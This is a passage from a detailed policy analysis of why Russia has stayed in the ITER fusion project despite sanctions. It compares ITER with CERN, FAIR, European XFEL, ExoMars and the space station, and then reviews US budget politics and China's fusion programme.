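| 3ea | Russian-flagged ships in EU ports | A permit, for nuclear fuel and goods strictly necessary to run nuclear facilities |
| 3g and 3i | Imports of iron, steel and other listed goods from Russia | A permit |
| 3k | Exports of listed industrial goods, including some pumps and valves | A permit |
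| 5k | Public procurement contracts with Russian suppliers | A permit |
| 5l | Public funding for Russian state bodies | No permit |
| 5n | Engineering, accounting and other professional services | A permit |

All these allowances except the one on ships extend to "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research and development". That describes ITER well, although the regulation does not define the term. ITER also has its own sanctions exemption. *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (Science|Business, July 2022) reported that EU sanctions contained an "explicit carve-out" for the project. Article 5l, which the EU added in April 2022, exempts intergovernmental cooperation under the ITER Agreement by name. Euratom can therefore keep paying for a project that involves Russian state institutes.

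The exemption that names ITER covers only public funding. A European company that wants to send a sensitive measuring instrument to a Russian laboratory testing ITER equipment must apply to its own government and show that the instrument is for civil research and a civilian user. The government must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the user might be military, or if the user is on the EU's list of military end-users. That list includes the All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics, a nuclear research centre that might pass for a civilian one but also works on nuclear weapons. A Russian institute that does both fusion and weapons research could therefore be refused equipment even if it needed that equipment for ITER.

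Russia's access to knowledge is less certain. The regulation forbids anyone to license patents or trade secrets related to dual-use goods to Russian users. The permit clause mentions goods, technology and technical or financial assistance, but not intellectual property licences. A lawyer could argue that "technology" includes them. If it does not, European owners may be unable to give Russia some of the free licences that the ITER Agreement promises every Member, and the agreement's exception for national export controls would probably excuse them. Russia could then remain a full Member but learn less than the others.

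### Why the American policy did not reach ITER

The White House imposed economic sanctions and export controls soon after the invasion, but it said nothing about science until 11 June 2022, when it prohibited most new federally funded partnerships with Russian state institutions. Partnerships that had begun before the invasion could run to completion, and those required by binding international agreements could continue, Ambrose reported; ITER met both conditions.

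A White House spokesperson gave a different reason, that there was "no provision for expulsion of a member state". This was true, but it does not fully explain the decision, because the policy concerned what Americans did, and the United States could have reduced its own contact with Russian scientists without expelling Russia. It could also have given notice to leave ITER, as the treaty had allowed since 2017, though it would still have owed its share of construction. Because the policy made an exception for binding agreements, the administration did not have to do either.

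The ITER Council also kept working. ITER's Director-General, Bernard Bigot, died in May 2022, less than three months after the invasion, and his successor needed the votes of all seven Members. Within a few months, Russia and the governments that were arming Ukraine agreed on Pietro Barabaschi, who took office that October.

### What Russia supplies

Russia is responsible for 25 of the reactor's systems, and more than 50 of its institutes and companies have worked on them, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). The following systems are among the most important.

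| Russian contribution | What it does | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superconductor for the toroidal field coils | Carries current in the D-shaped magnets around the plasma | Delivered and wound into finished coils |
| Poloidal field coil 1 | Helps shape and position the plasma from the top of the machine | Sailed in November 2022; now on site |
| Upper ports of the vacuum vessel | Give access to the chamber from above | On the vessel sectors |
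| Busbars, switchgear and resistors | Feed current to the magnets and safely absorb their energy in a fault | Deliveries by road continued through 2022 |
| Gyrotrons | Heat the plasma with powerful microwaves | On site for integration in July 2026 |
| Port plug test facility | Tests the equipment that will fill the vessel's openings | On site for integration in July 2026 |

Russian industry also contributes the dome of the divertor and panels for the wall that faces the plasma. The divertor sits at the bottom of the chamber and removes heat and waste gas.

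Russia has also gained from this work. Sputnik calls a domestic superconductor industry Russia's greatest benefit from ITER. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, set up a plant in Glazov to make the reactor's parts, and it can produce 30 tonnes of superconductor a year, according to Harici. The plant is still useful to Russia now that ITER has its conductor.

### The coil that could not find a ship

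Poloidal field coil 1 is about ten metres wide and weighs around 200 tonnes, so it had to travel by sea. In July 2022 Leonardo Biagioni, the deputy chief financial officer of Europe's Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, told a conference that some Russian shipments were suspended or delayed "because we are not finding a way to move items". He cited restrictions on Russian ships in European ports and said the sanctions would "most likely" delay the project. An ITER spokesman disagreed, saying that the conflict had had "remarkably little effect", that workers in St Petersburg were packing the coil, and that he saw "no issues with that shipment".

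Biagioni was right about the coil, which should have left in May but did not sail until November. The spokesman then told Science|Business that the problem had been finding a ship. The sanctions rules partly explain this. A Russian-flagged ship needed a permit to enter a European port, and the permit clause covers goods "strictly necessary for the functioning" of civil nuclear facilities, a description that poorly fits a magnet for an unfinished experiment. A non-Russian ship could legally have carried the coil under an exemption, but shipowners and insurers were not obliged to do business with Russia.

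The delay did little harm, because the crew would not need the coil for several years and defects in the vacuum vessel were about to stop assembly anyway. Electrical equipment kept arriving by road throughout 2022, usually a few weeks late. A shortage of ships would have done far more harm if the vacuum vessel had been sound and the crew had been waiting for a Russian part.

In March 2022 the sanctions also disrupted shipments from a supplier in Moscow to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private American fusion company. That suggests Russian fusion equipment was not generally protected from the sanctions, although the company was in a different country from ITER and bound by different laws.

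### The auditors' warning

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, published its own warning in November 2022, the month the coil sailed. It said Russia's involvement "presents a risk of further delays and increased costs", because Russia owed both parts and annual cash payments. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reported that ITER rejected this. ITER's spokesman said he had seen nothing to indicate delays in Russian contributions, although the coil had just left six months late.

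Fusion for Energy was more careful, saying that it expected Russia to do its utmost "to find a solution to provide both its in-kind and in-cash contribution" and that nobody could yet put a figure on the effect. The need for "a solution" implies that sending money had also become difficult. By then, the EU had cut several large Russian banks off from the international payment network, and European banks were wary of Russian transfers even when the law allowed them.

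Russia still seems to have paid its cash contributions. Russia, South Korea and China each have the same share of the cost, and by the end of 2024 Russia's total payments were only €18 million below South Korea's and €30 million below China's. Each gap is less than half of what a Member with that share would pay in a year at current rates. Russia could have been a few months late, but it cannot have stopped paying for long before 2025.

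When the European Parliament reviewed Fusion for Energy's 2022 accounts, it repeated the auditors' concern. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, it also worried that inflation, first from the pandemic and then from the war, would add €144 million in 2008 prices to the agency's costs. So the war's best-documented cost to ITER came from European inflation, which would have happened whether or not Russia was a Member.

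### The argument in Brussels

In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. The Commission had just published a plan for the EU to stop buying Russian oil, gas and nuclear fuel, and they complained that it "is silent on fusion energy", according to the KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics. One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's full membership "deeply problematic" but accepted that removing Russia could endanger the whole project.

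That July, Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, answered that only Moscow could decide whether to leave and that its influence had been "minimised", in the words of a Euractiv summary on Ground News (2025). His first point describes the treaty fairly, but the second is harder to accept. Although the EU and its allies can outvote Russia on annual budgets, Russia can still veto a new Director-General, a larger total budget or an extension of the treaty beyond 2042. The project will need at least one of these decisions within the next year.

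Lapenko, writing for the Ukrainian organisation DiXi Group in January 2026, objected to the exemption, calling ITER "a sanctions exception that operates in the interests of the aggressor state". In her view, Russia uses the project to gain knowledge of superconductors, cryogenics and radiation-resistant materials, some of it with military uses. Many of the Russian institutes involved, including some tied to the Kurchatov Institute, also work for the defence sector. She added that ITER's legal immunities as an international organisation make sanctions harder to supervise.

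She also wrote that Russia had strengthened its role as a supplier since the invasion, which is doubtful. The Members agreed who would make what before they signed the treaty, and the parts she mentions, such as magnets and sections of the vessel, were already in Russia's share. Her point about the institutes is stronger, because ITER's rules can limit what its staff send to Moscow but cannot stop what an engineer learns in a fusion laboratory from reaching a weapons laboratory in the same organisation.

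*Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, a July 2026 commentary by Oleksandr Danylyuk and Darya Dolzikova of the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Rosatom, which runs Russia's nuclear weapons complex, has expanded into conventional arms during the war. The head of one of its research centres said that it makes more than 100,000 drone warheads a year. Rosatom also manages the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops seized from Ukraine. The EU has sanctioned some of its subsidiaries but not the parent company, and in 2025 EU countries still imported about €780 million of enriched uranium, fuel assemblies and reactor parts from Russia.

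The Chepetsk Mechanical Plant in Glazov connects these military activities with ITER. This Rosatom plant made superconductor for the reactor and, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Danylyuk and Dolzikova, also makes armour-piercing tank rounds. Orders for ITER therefore helped to keep a supplier of the Russian army in business, though this is not evidence that they helped Russia to make ammunition, because superconducting wire is no use in a tank round. The plant's two roles also make it difficult to label Rosatom's factories as either civil or military.

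Danylyuk and Dolzikova want the EU to sanction Rosatom as a whole, including its international projects, and license exceptions only for narrow purposes, such as running existing reactors safely. Their commentary does not discuss ITER, but these sanctions would affect it because Russia's Domestic Agency for ITER is part of Rosatom. European companies could no longer deal with the agency unless the EU kept a separate exemption for ITER, as it did in 2022.

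### The case for continuing

Supporters of Russia's continued membership can point out that Russia puts money into ITER. The Russian government pays its own factories to make parts, sends the parts to France and contributes cash to run the site. By contrast, when the EU buys uranium from Rosatom, the money goes to Russia. If sanctions are meant to reduce Russia's income, excluding it from ITER would do very little to achieve that, and the remaining Members would have to replace both the parts and the cash.

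A break would also be hard to limit to Russia. China and India have not joined the Western sanctions. If the EU stopped working with a Member that was meeting its obligations, both countries would have reason to wonder how safe their own investments in Europe were.

Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, called ITER "a unique space of trust" when he visited in July 2026. His government has an obvious interest in describing it that way. The EU has its own interest in the reactor. On a visit to the site on 7 September, Jørgensen called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said he wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise it, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Another delay to the reactor would set back those ambitions.

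Critics can reply that membership is valuable to Russia mainly for the scientific results, the rights to other Members' inventions and a respected place in Western science, none of which appears in a balance of payments. It is very difficult to estimate how much these are worth to the Russian state, and the two sides in Brussels mostly disagree about this.

### Closer ties in 2026

Russia's participation has grown in some ways. At the end of 2024, Russians made up 8.5% of the ITER Organization's 1,092 staff, according to ITER (2025). A year later the total was the same, but the Russian share had risen to 9.4%, an increase of about ten people.

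On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet physicists built the first tokamak in 1954. The agreement provides for joint research, exchanges of scientific information, training and shared supervision of doctoral students, according to ITER (2026). On the same trip Barabaschi spoke at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, the Russian government's main annual business event. The institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, moderated the session. The institute also gave Barabaschi an honorary doctorate.

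The institute's director, Iuliia Diakova, brought a delegation to France on 15 July to discuss the work. The ITER Organization listed three possible subjects: disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and can damage the machine; runaway electrons, which a disruption can accelerate until they burn into the wall; and training people to operate tokamaks. The ITER Organization has good scientific reasons to want help with all three, and none has an obvious military use.

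But ITER had no duty to sign such an agreement. The treaty obliges Members to supply parts and money, but does not require the Director-General to appear at a Russian political showcase in the fifth year of the war. The Director-General's trip to St Petersburg in 2026 to sign the agreement was a considerable change from 2014, when the Council would not meet there.

On 2 December 2026 Kovalchuk told a conference of young scientists in St Petersburg that Russians would take up a number of posts in ITER's management. "We have agreed" on this, he said, without naming the posts or who had agreed to it. The claim comes only from the Russian side, through state media. He made it just after the first contracts were due to end in ITER's latest round of job cuts, so there may have been few vacancies.

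The Council fills the most senior posts below the Director-General, so for those Russia would need votes from Members that have imposed sanctions on it. Under the draft voting rules, Russia, China and India together have three of the six votes required. They would also need the support of either Euratom or all three of Japan, South Korea and the United States. For lower posts, Barabaschi's agreement might be enough. His term ends in October 2027, and he cannot stay on without Russia's vote. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Russia, but he needs the votes of the United States and Euratom just as much.

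EU sanctions probably would not prevent such appointments. Since March 2023 they have barred Russians from the governing bodies of companies that own or run critical infrastructure, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database. ITER supplies no electricity, so it is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

### Law, parts, exemptions or low military value

The treaty explains why Russia has kept its seat, but it does little to explain why practical cooperation has continued. A government can honour a treaty and still refuse permits, restrict visits and delay shipments at the border. The EU and the United States did more than the treaty required by allowing most working cooperation to continue.

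Dependence on Russian parts better explains why Russia stayed in during 2022. The top magnet was still in St Petersburg, much of the electrical equipment was on its way, and the gyrotrons were still to come. Other suppliers could have made all of these, as China did with one of Europe's coils, but that would have been expensive and taken years. This dependence should fall with each delivery, yet cooperation grew closer in 2026, when most of the large Russian parts had already arrived. The need for Russia's money may have partly replaced the need for its parts. Russia's one-eleventh share of the ITER Organization's annual cash income would be about €77 million. If Russia is still paying, losing that sum would add almost half to a shortfall that staff unions estimate at €170 million a year.

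The EU wrote the sanctions exemption that made the deliveries legal, partly for reasons that have little to do with ITER. New EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and several members run Soviet-designed power stations on Russian fuel. Hungary is also building new reactors with Rosatom. Most of the allowances in the regulation protect nuclear energy in general, and ITER benefits from them too. But the regulation also has a clause on public funding specifically for ITER, which suggests that EU governments deliberately chose to keep the project going.

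Low military value probably made that choice easier. Governments declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958, and Rosatom's importance to the war lies in warheads and shells, which don't depend on tokamaks. But low military value is unlikely to have been decisive, because the same regulation also allows permits for intergovernmental cooperation in space, which has obvious military uses. With both space stations and ITER, several governments have promised by treaty to build and run a machine together, and none can easily replace what a partner supplies.

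Russia also chose to stay. At any time since the invasion, it could have given notice to withdraw or held back the coil to put pressure on Europe. But leaving would not have cancelled its share of the construction cost, and withholding parts would have endangered its access to a reactor that its scientists helped invent. Most of Russia's hardware is now in France, so it has less to withhold than in 2022. Its strongest remaining leverage is its vote on who runs the project after October 2027.

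## Why did other joint science projects cut Russia off?

In TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*, Leonid Khimchenko, deputy director of Russia's Domestic Agency, said that ITER would not follow CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in ending its work with Russia. He said that the ITER Agreement has no way to exclude a partner and that Russia would be very difficult to replace, "if it is possible at all".

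Khimchenko has an interest in making Russia sound indispensable, but other projects provide a rough test of both claims. Five of them, including CERN, had Russian partners in February 2022 and had to decide whether to keep working with them. Treaties protected Russia's place in two of the five, both in Germany, but those two stopped working with Russian institutes anyway.

### CERN was free to give notice

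Russia was an observer on CERN's governing Council but never a member state. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked on CERN's experiments under a cooperation agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023).

The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion. In June it announced plans to end its agreement with Russia, a step that CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, described to AP as "leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. Because the agreement renewed automatically, the Council had to act to end it, but it could do so without breaking a promise or asking for Russia's consent.

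The long notice period made the break much easier. Russian scientists who already held passes could keep working until the last day, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), and used the time to hand over their tasks. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, said in the dpa news agency report *Russland fliegt bei weltgrößter Forschungsmaschine raus* (2024) that CERN could not keep one detector component running but that this was "no large gap". CERN and its partners also had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and 50 million over several years for equipment Russia had promised, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). These are small sums for a laboratory that spends more than a billion francs a year.

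CERN therefore lacked both features that Khimchenko credits with protecting Russia's place in ITER. It could lawfully end the relationship, and it could manage without Russian parts. The CERN case alone does not show which mattered more.

CERN treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, differently. The institute is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries and had its own agreement with CERN, due to expire in January 2025. In March 2022 CERN's Council suspended the institute's observer status and ruled out new collaborations, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022). But it left the agreement in force, so existing projects continue with the scientists already involved.

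Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, objects that the Dubna institute works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions. Physics Today reports that nearly 80% of the Dubna institute's budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. Supporters of CERN's link with Dubna want to keep a channel open for the future. The CERN Council could have ended its agreement with Dubna too, so its decision to keep it was political. The institute's international status seems to have given the Council a reason to make an exception.

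### FAIR kept the shareholder and cancelled the parts

The closest comparison with ITER is FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. Governments founded it by treaty in 2010 and contribute both cash and finished components. Russia's shareholder is Rosatom, which also runs Russia's Domestic Agency for ITER. The Russian share is 17.45%, or €252.8 million, according to *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten*, the German government's answer to a parliamentary question in March 2024.

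FAIR says that the treaty is still valid and that independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding Russia. But on 17 March 2022 the other European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia "immediately" (FAIR, 2022). In April, the EU's fifth sanctions package banned public contracts with Russian suppliers and gave buyers until 10 October to end existing ones. FAIR ended its contracts that month. The same package exempts ITER by name.

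BDO's *Prüfungsbericht*, the auditors' report on FAIR for 2022, records a write-off of €27.2 million for the cancelled contracts. In another passage, the management gives the same figure as the full value of the contracts and says FAIR had spent only about half of it, so the actual loss may have been smaller. A task force found that other suppliers could make every component FAIR needed. FAIR has ordered the replacements mainly in Europe. They added to the cost and delayed the work, but in 2023 the managers could not yet say by how much.

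FAIR was vulnerable to the ban because it had ordered these parts from Russian suppliers and was paying for them out of its own cash budget. At ITER, Russia's Domestic Agency buys the Russian parts, so the ITER Organization has far fewer contracts with Russian companies to cancel. Contributions in kind may therefore have protected ITER from sanctions in a way its founders did not plan.

The Russian shareholder in FAIR has contributed every year except 2022, though less than its share, according to FAIR's latest annual report, *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*. The Russian money for bringing the machine into service is blocked. The shareholders approved €93.9 million for this work in 2026, of which FAIR could use only €77.6 million. Talks with the Russian shareholder in 2025 about these costs and later running costs produced no agreement.

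FAIR can manage without the missing money largely because Germany pays for most of the project. The German shareholder provides €2.19 billion of the €2.71 billion in cash available for construction, or about 81%. The German government says that when costs rose, Germany advanced €518 million and ruled out negotiating with Russia over its part. Euratom, which pays less than half of ITER's construction cost, would find it much harder to carry on alone.

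### European XFEL barred Russian users but kept Russia's vote

European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg that has been running since 2017, is also based on an international treaty, which ten countries agreed on in November 2009 (European XFEL, 2024). Cramer writes in *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities* that Russia contributed about €250 million, filling a gap that Spain, Italy and others had left after the 2008 financial crisis.

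The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow holds 26% of the shares in European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility, second only to Germany. The facility's annual report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023*, says that the institute was still paying its contributions and that shareholders' meetings and votes were going ahead as usual. But the facility does not admit researchers from Russian institutions, and its management gives EU sanctions as the reason.

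Russia's share of the running costs fell to about 17% in 2024, because the shareholders had begun to factor in how much each country used the laser. Bernd Ebeling, the facility's head of press relations, told T-invariant, an online magazine about Russian science, that Russia would get no compensation for lost research time. He explained in *Non-free laser on free electrons* that shareholders do not buy time on the machine, because the facility awards it free for scientific merit. Russians who work at institutes outside Russia can still apply for time.

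By 2022 the laser was complete, so Russia had no parts left to withhold. Unlike the laser project, ITER still works with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, and its Director-General signed a new research agreement with the institute in June 2026.

National policy may explain some of this difference. Soon after the invasion, the German research ministry told all German research institutes to suspend cooperation with Russian ones, according to KTH's *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus*. FAIR and European XFEL are limited companies under German law. The ITER Organization is an international body with legal immunities, and no single government can give it such an order.

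### Europe's space agency left one project and stayed in another

The European Space Agency (ESA) and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, were partners in the ExoMars rover and the International Space Station. Under the two agencies' agreement on ExoMars, Russia was to provide the rocket, most of the landing platform and the small radioactive heaters that would keep the rover warm. In March 2022, six months before the planned launch, ESA's member states suspended the work with Roscosmos, and ESA ended it that July.

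ESA depended heavily on Russian hardware, and replacing it was slow. European governments agreed to pay for a new lander, NASA agreed to help with the launch, the heaters and the braking engines, and ESA set a new launch date of 2028. The break with Russia delayed the mission by six years, but a finished rover can be stored without putting anyone in danger.

The partners in the International Space Station could not pause its operation. It has had a crew since 2000, and thin air at its altitude slows it down, so it sinks unless engines regularly push it back up. In 2022 Russian engines did most of this work, while American solar panels supplied some of the power for the Russian section. Neither Russia nor the United States could have run the station safely alone at short notice.

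The 1998 treaty on the International Space Station binds its partners less tightly than the ITER Agreement does, because any of them can leave on one year's notice. In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. The US government tightened its export controls on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, but still allowed licences for government space cooperation. American cargo ships have since raised the station's orbit too, so the United States depends less on Russia than it did in 2022.

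ESA stopped working with Russia on ExoMars but not on the space station. The consequences of stopping explain this better than ESA's opinion of Russia does. Pausing ExoMars delayed it by years and cost money, whereas pausing work on the station could have led to deaths and the loss of the station. ITER falls between the two. A half-built reactor can stand idle without danger, but the Members would have to keep paying its staff while they looked for new suppliers.

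### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six projects as they stood after the invasion.

| Project and Russia's legal position | Could others replace the Russian parts? | Did sanctions law make an exemption? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITER: party to a treaty | Yes, but slowly and at high cost | Yes, by name for public funding, with permits for other work | Parts, staff and research continued |
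| CERN: observer, with a five-year agreement | Mostly, at modest cost | Not the deciding factor, because the Council chose to end the agreement | Cooperation ended in 2024, except with Dubna |
| FAIR: party to a treaty, and shareholder | Yes, at extra cost | None that saved the supply contracts | Russia kept its shares and paid in part; joint work stopped |
| European XFEL: party to a treaty, and shareholder | No need, because the machine was complete | None that let Russian users in | Russia kept its vote and paid; its institutes lost access |
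| ExoMars: agreement between agencies | Yes, with a six-year delay | Permits were possible for intergovernmental space projects | Cooperation ended in 2022 |
| Space station: party to a treaty | Not quickly or safely | Yes, through licences | Joint operation continued |

Khimchenko's first reason explains less than he suggests, because a right to remain does not by itself keep a member working. FAIR and European XFEL had no lawful way to remove Russia either, and their treaties protected its shares but not the scientific work.

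The evidence supports his second reason better. The space station partners depended on one another every day and kept working together, even though the treaty made it easy to leave. But needing Russian parts is not always enough to keep a partnership going. ESA accepted a long delay to ExoMars to do without them.

We cannot separate these causes with only six cases. ITER and the space station each had a treaty, Russian parts that were hard to replace, and some allowance in sanctions law. FAIR and European XFEL had only the treaty. ExoMars had the parts and perhaps the allowance, but no treaty that gave Russia a place. A project may need all three to keep working with Russia, or a treaty and one of the others may be enough. To find out, we would need a project with a treaty and hard-to-replace Russian parts but no allowance in sanctions law, and none of the six fits.

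Governments may also have made the exemptions because they already wanted to keep cooperating, as the EU's clause for ITER suggests, in which case the exemptions were not a separate cause. At FAIR, the European shareholders stopped cooperating with Russia three weeks before the EU banned the contracts, so the ban did not cause the initial break. FAIR, a nuclear physics centre, might have sought a permit under the allowance for civil nuclear research, but its shareholders had already decided against working with Russia.

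Differences in membership may also explain why some projects cut Russia off and others didn't. The United States is a full partner in both projects that kept working with Russia and in none of the four that stopped. ITER also includes China and India, whereas European governments dominate the projects that cut Russia off. All six cases involve Russia and the same war, and the United States and the EU might treat China differently in a crisis because China supplies far more of what their industries need than Russia did.

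## Have the United States, China and Britain stayed committed?

The United States has come closer to leaving ITER than any other Member since the treaty took effect, and its complaints have mostly been about cost and management. China has kept paying and delivering while it builds a larger fusion programme of its own. Britain lost its place when it left the EU, and in 2023 it decided not to rejoin.

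### The Senate votes to leave

Congress first cut American funding for ITER in December 2007, two months after the treaty entered into force. It reduced the money for the 2008 fiscal year to less than a quarter of the $160 million planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER—An International Nuclear Fusion Research and Development Facility* (2025). Funding recovered the next year, but the projected cost of the American share has grown from an upper estimate of $2.2 billion in 2008 to $6.5 billion now.

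In June 2014 a Senate subcommittee approved a bill ordering the United States to withdraw from ITER. Kramer (2014), in *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*, reported that the bill included $75 million to pay for contracts already signed with American companies. Senator Lamar Alexander said leaving would save at least $3.9 billion. The House of Representatives wanted to spend $225 million on ITER that year. In December the two chambers agreed on $150 million, the amount President Obama had requested, and dropped the order to withdraw.

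Alexander's saving depended on breaking the ITER Agreement, which requires a Member to pay its share of construction even if it leaves. But the other Members had no court in which to collect the debt, so the threat to leave was credible.

The Senate Appropriations Committee voted again to end the funding in each of the next two years. Senator Dianne Feinstein called it a "tough decision" that would free up money for American laboratories and universities, according to AIP's *Senate Moving Fast on DOE Spending Bill that Defunds ITER*. The House restored the money every time.

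Contributions in kind are supposed to prevent this by giving politicians local jobs to protect. Yet Alexander represented Tennessee, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory manages the American contribution, and Feinstein represented California, where General Atomics was building ITER's central magnet. Both states also have large national laboratories that stood to gain if ITER's money went to other research.

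### Parts without cash

Congress took a milder step to show its displeasure. Starting with the 2016 budget, it withheld the American cash contribution but kept paying for parts, according to *Science Committee Seeks Renewed Commitment to Fusion Research* (Thomas, 2018). This supports the argument for contributions in kind better than the senators' votes do, because the cash would have gone to France, while the parts came from American factories.

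By April 2018 the United States was $65 million behind on its cash contributions to ITER, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project* (2018). For the 2019 fiscal year it was due to provide $163 million in parts and $50 million in cash, but the Trump administration requested only $75 million for parts and none for cash. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's Director-General, went to Washington to warn that he might have to announce a delay by June.

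Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, argued for paying in full. China, India, Japan and Russia would share the results, he said, and "we cannot afford to lose our seat at the table". He added that the United States wanted foreign partners for a neutrino experiment near Chicago and could hardly expect their money if it did not keep its own promises.

The United States seems to have made up the missing cash later. In 2022 Congress added $256 million for ITER outside the normal budget, including $66 million in cash. By the end of 2024, American cash payments totaled €581 million, more than those of any other Member with a one-eleventh share. Part of this may have replaced components that the United States no longer had to make.

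### Every review said to stay

Official reviews have consistently recommended that the United States stay in ITER. In 2016 Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, called it "the best candidate today to demonstrate sustained burning plasma", meaning a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions. Ambrose reported that Moniz advised remaining until 2018 and then reassessing. In 2018 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that ITER was the most cost-effective way for the United States to study a burning plasma at the scale of a power plant. The panel also called for a national programme leading to a smaller pilot plant.

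In 2024 a subcommittee of the US Energy Department's fusion advisers examined ten existing or proposed facilities. It rated ITER "absolutely central" and put it among the four that would do most to speed up fusion energy. Fusion scientists have an interest in large fusion projects, but these advisers were comparing ITER with American facilities that could have used the money.

When ITER's manufacturing defects became known, members of Congress did not repeat the threats of a decade earlier, and AIP noted that the project was "now deep into construction". But Congress never gave ITER all the money it had authorised. A 2020 law allowed up to $419 million for 2024, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, and Congress provided $240 million.

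### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The second Trump administration is again reassessing ITER's place in American fusion policy. The White House called the project "overbudget" in its 2027 budget and proposed moving money to "domestic fusion technologies that demonstrate performance". The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the figures below.

| Millions of dollars | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
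| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITER | 200.0 | 170.7 | 77.5 |
| Partnerships with private companies | 71.2 | 100.0 | 135.0 |
| All fusion research | 790.0 | 805.7 | 755.3 |

The administration had also asked for $77.5 million for 2026, and Congress provided more than twice as much. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says a House bill would give fusion research $800 million for 2027, but does not specify ITER's share. Congress had not agreed on a final budget by early December 2026.

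The department's request for 2027 includes "no cash contribution". Its payment schedule shows no new cash for 2026 either, only $1.9 million left over from earlier years. The schedule shows $703 million in cash deferred until after 2027.

So the United States is very probably one of the Members behind the cash shortfall that led to ITER's job cuts in 2026. It paid €61 million in 2024, and its full share would be about €77 million a year. Its missing payments could therefore account for a third to a half of the €170 million annual gap, which means at least one other Member must be paying less as well.

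By the end of the 2026 fiscal year, Congress had provided $3.28 billion of the expected $6.5 billion. The department plans to finish by late 2039, which would require about $250 million a year, or $140 million if the project uses none of its reserve for unexpected costs. At $77.5 million a year, the remaining work would take about forty years.

But the administration has not announced that the United States will leave ITER. President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation that the country belonged to and supported, which included ITER. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Renewable Energy Agency. ITER is not on the full list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*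 (2026). Trump added that his review of further findings "remains ongoing". Three months later his administration asked Congress to fund more ITER parts, which suggests that it did not then plan an early exit.

### Private companies and their earlier dates

By 2024 at least 45 companies were working on commercial fusion, 25 of them in the United States, and they had raised more than $7.1 billion. In a survey by their trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, 70% of respondents expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035. ITER does not plan to begin its main experiments with tritium until 2039.

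The companies have a reason to name early dates because they need to attract investors. They also disagreed about whether a plant would be commercially viable by then. ITER's record shows how unreliable fusion schedules can be, even when governments are paying.

Still, the companies have changed the alternative to ITER. Instead of building one huge national machine, a government can now pay part of the cost of several smaller ones, spend the money at home and hope that one works. The companies also compete with ITER for public money. They raised about $900 million in the year before the 2024 survey, including $426 million from governments.

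In April 2026 the US agency for high-risk energy research announced its largest fusion award, $135 million for work on technical problems blocking commercial plants. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) noted that the administration was also trying to cut the Energy Department's main fusion budget. Andrew Holland, the head of a fusion trade group, complained that one bureau was increasing funding while another was cutting it.

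Private fusion machines will not replace everything ITER offers. The Energy Department still values ITER as a place to study a burning plasma at industrial scale for minutes at a time, and as a source of orders for American suppliers, which also sell to private fusion companies. But if one of those companies produces large amounts of fusion power in the early 2030s, legislators will find it harder to justify paying for ITER until 2039.

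### What China gained

China's fusion laboratories started with second-hand equipment. In the early 1990s the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei rebuilt a Soviet tokamak, and a laboratory in Chengdu later reused the vacuum vessel of a German one. The Hefei institute then built EAST, the first tokamak of its kind whose magnets were all superconducting. EAST produced its first plasma in September 2006, two months before the Members signed the ITER Agreement. In January 2025 it held a well-confined plasma for 1,066 seconds, a record at the time.

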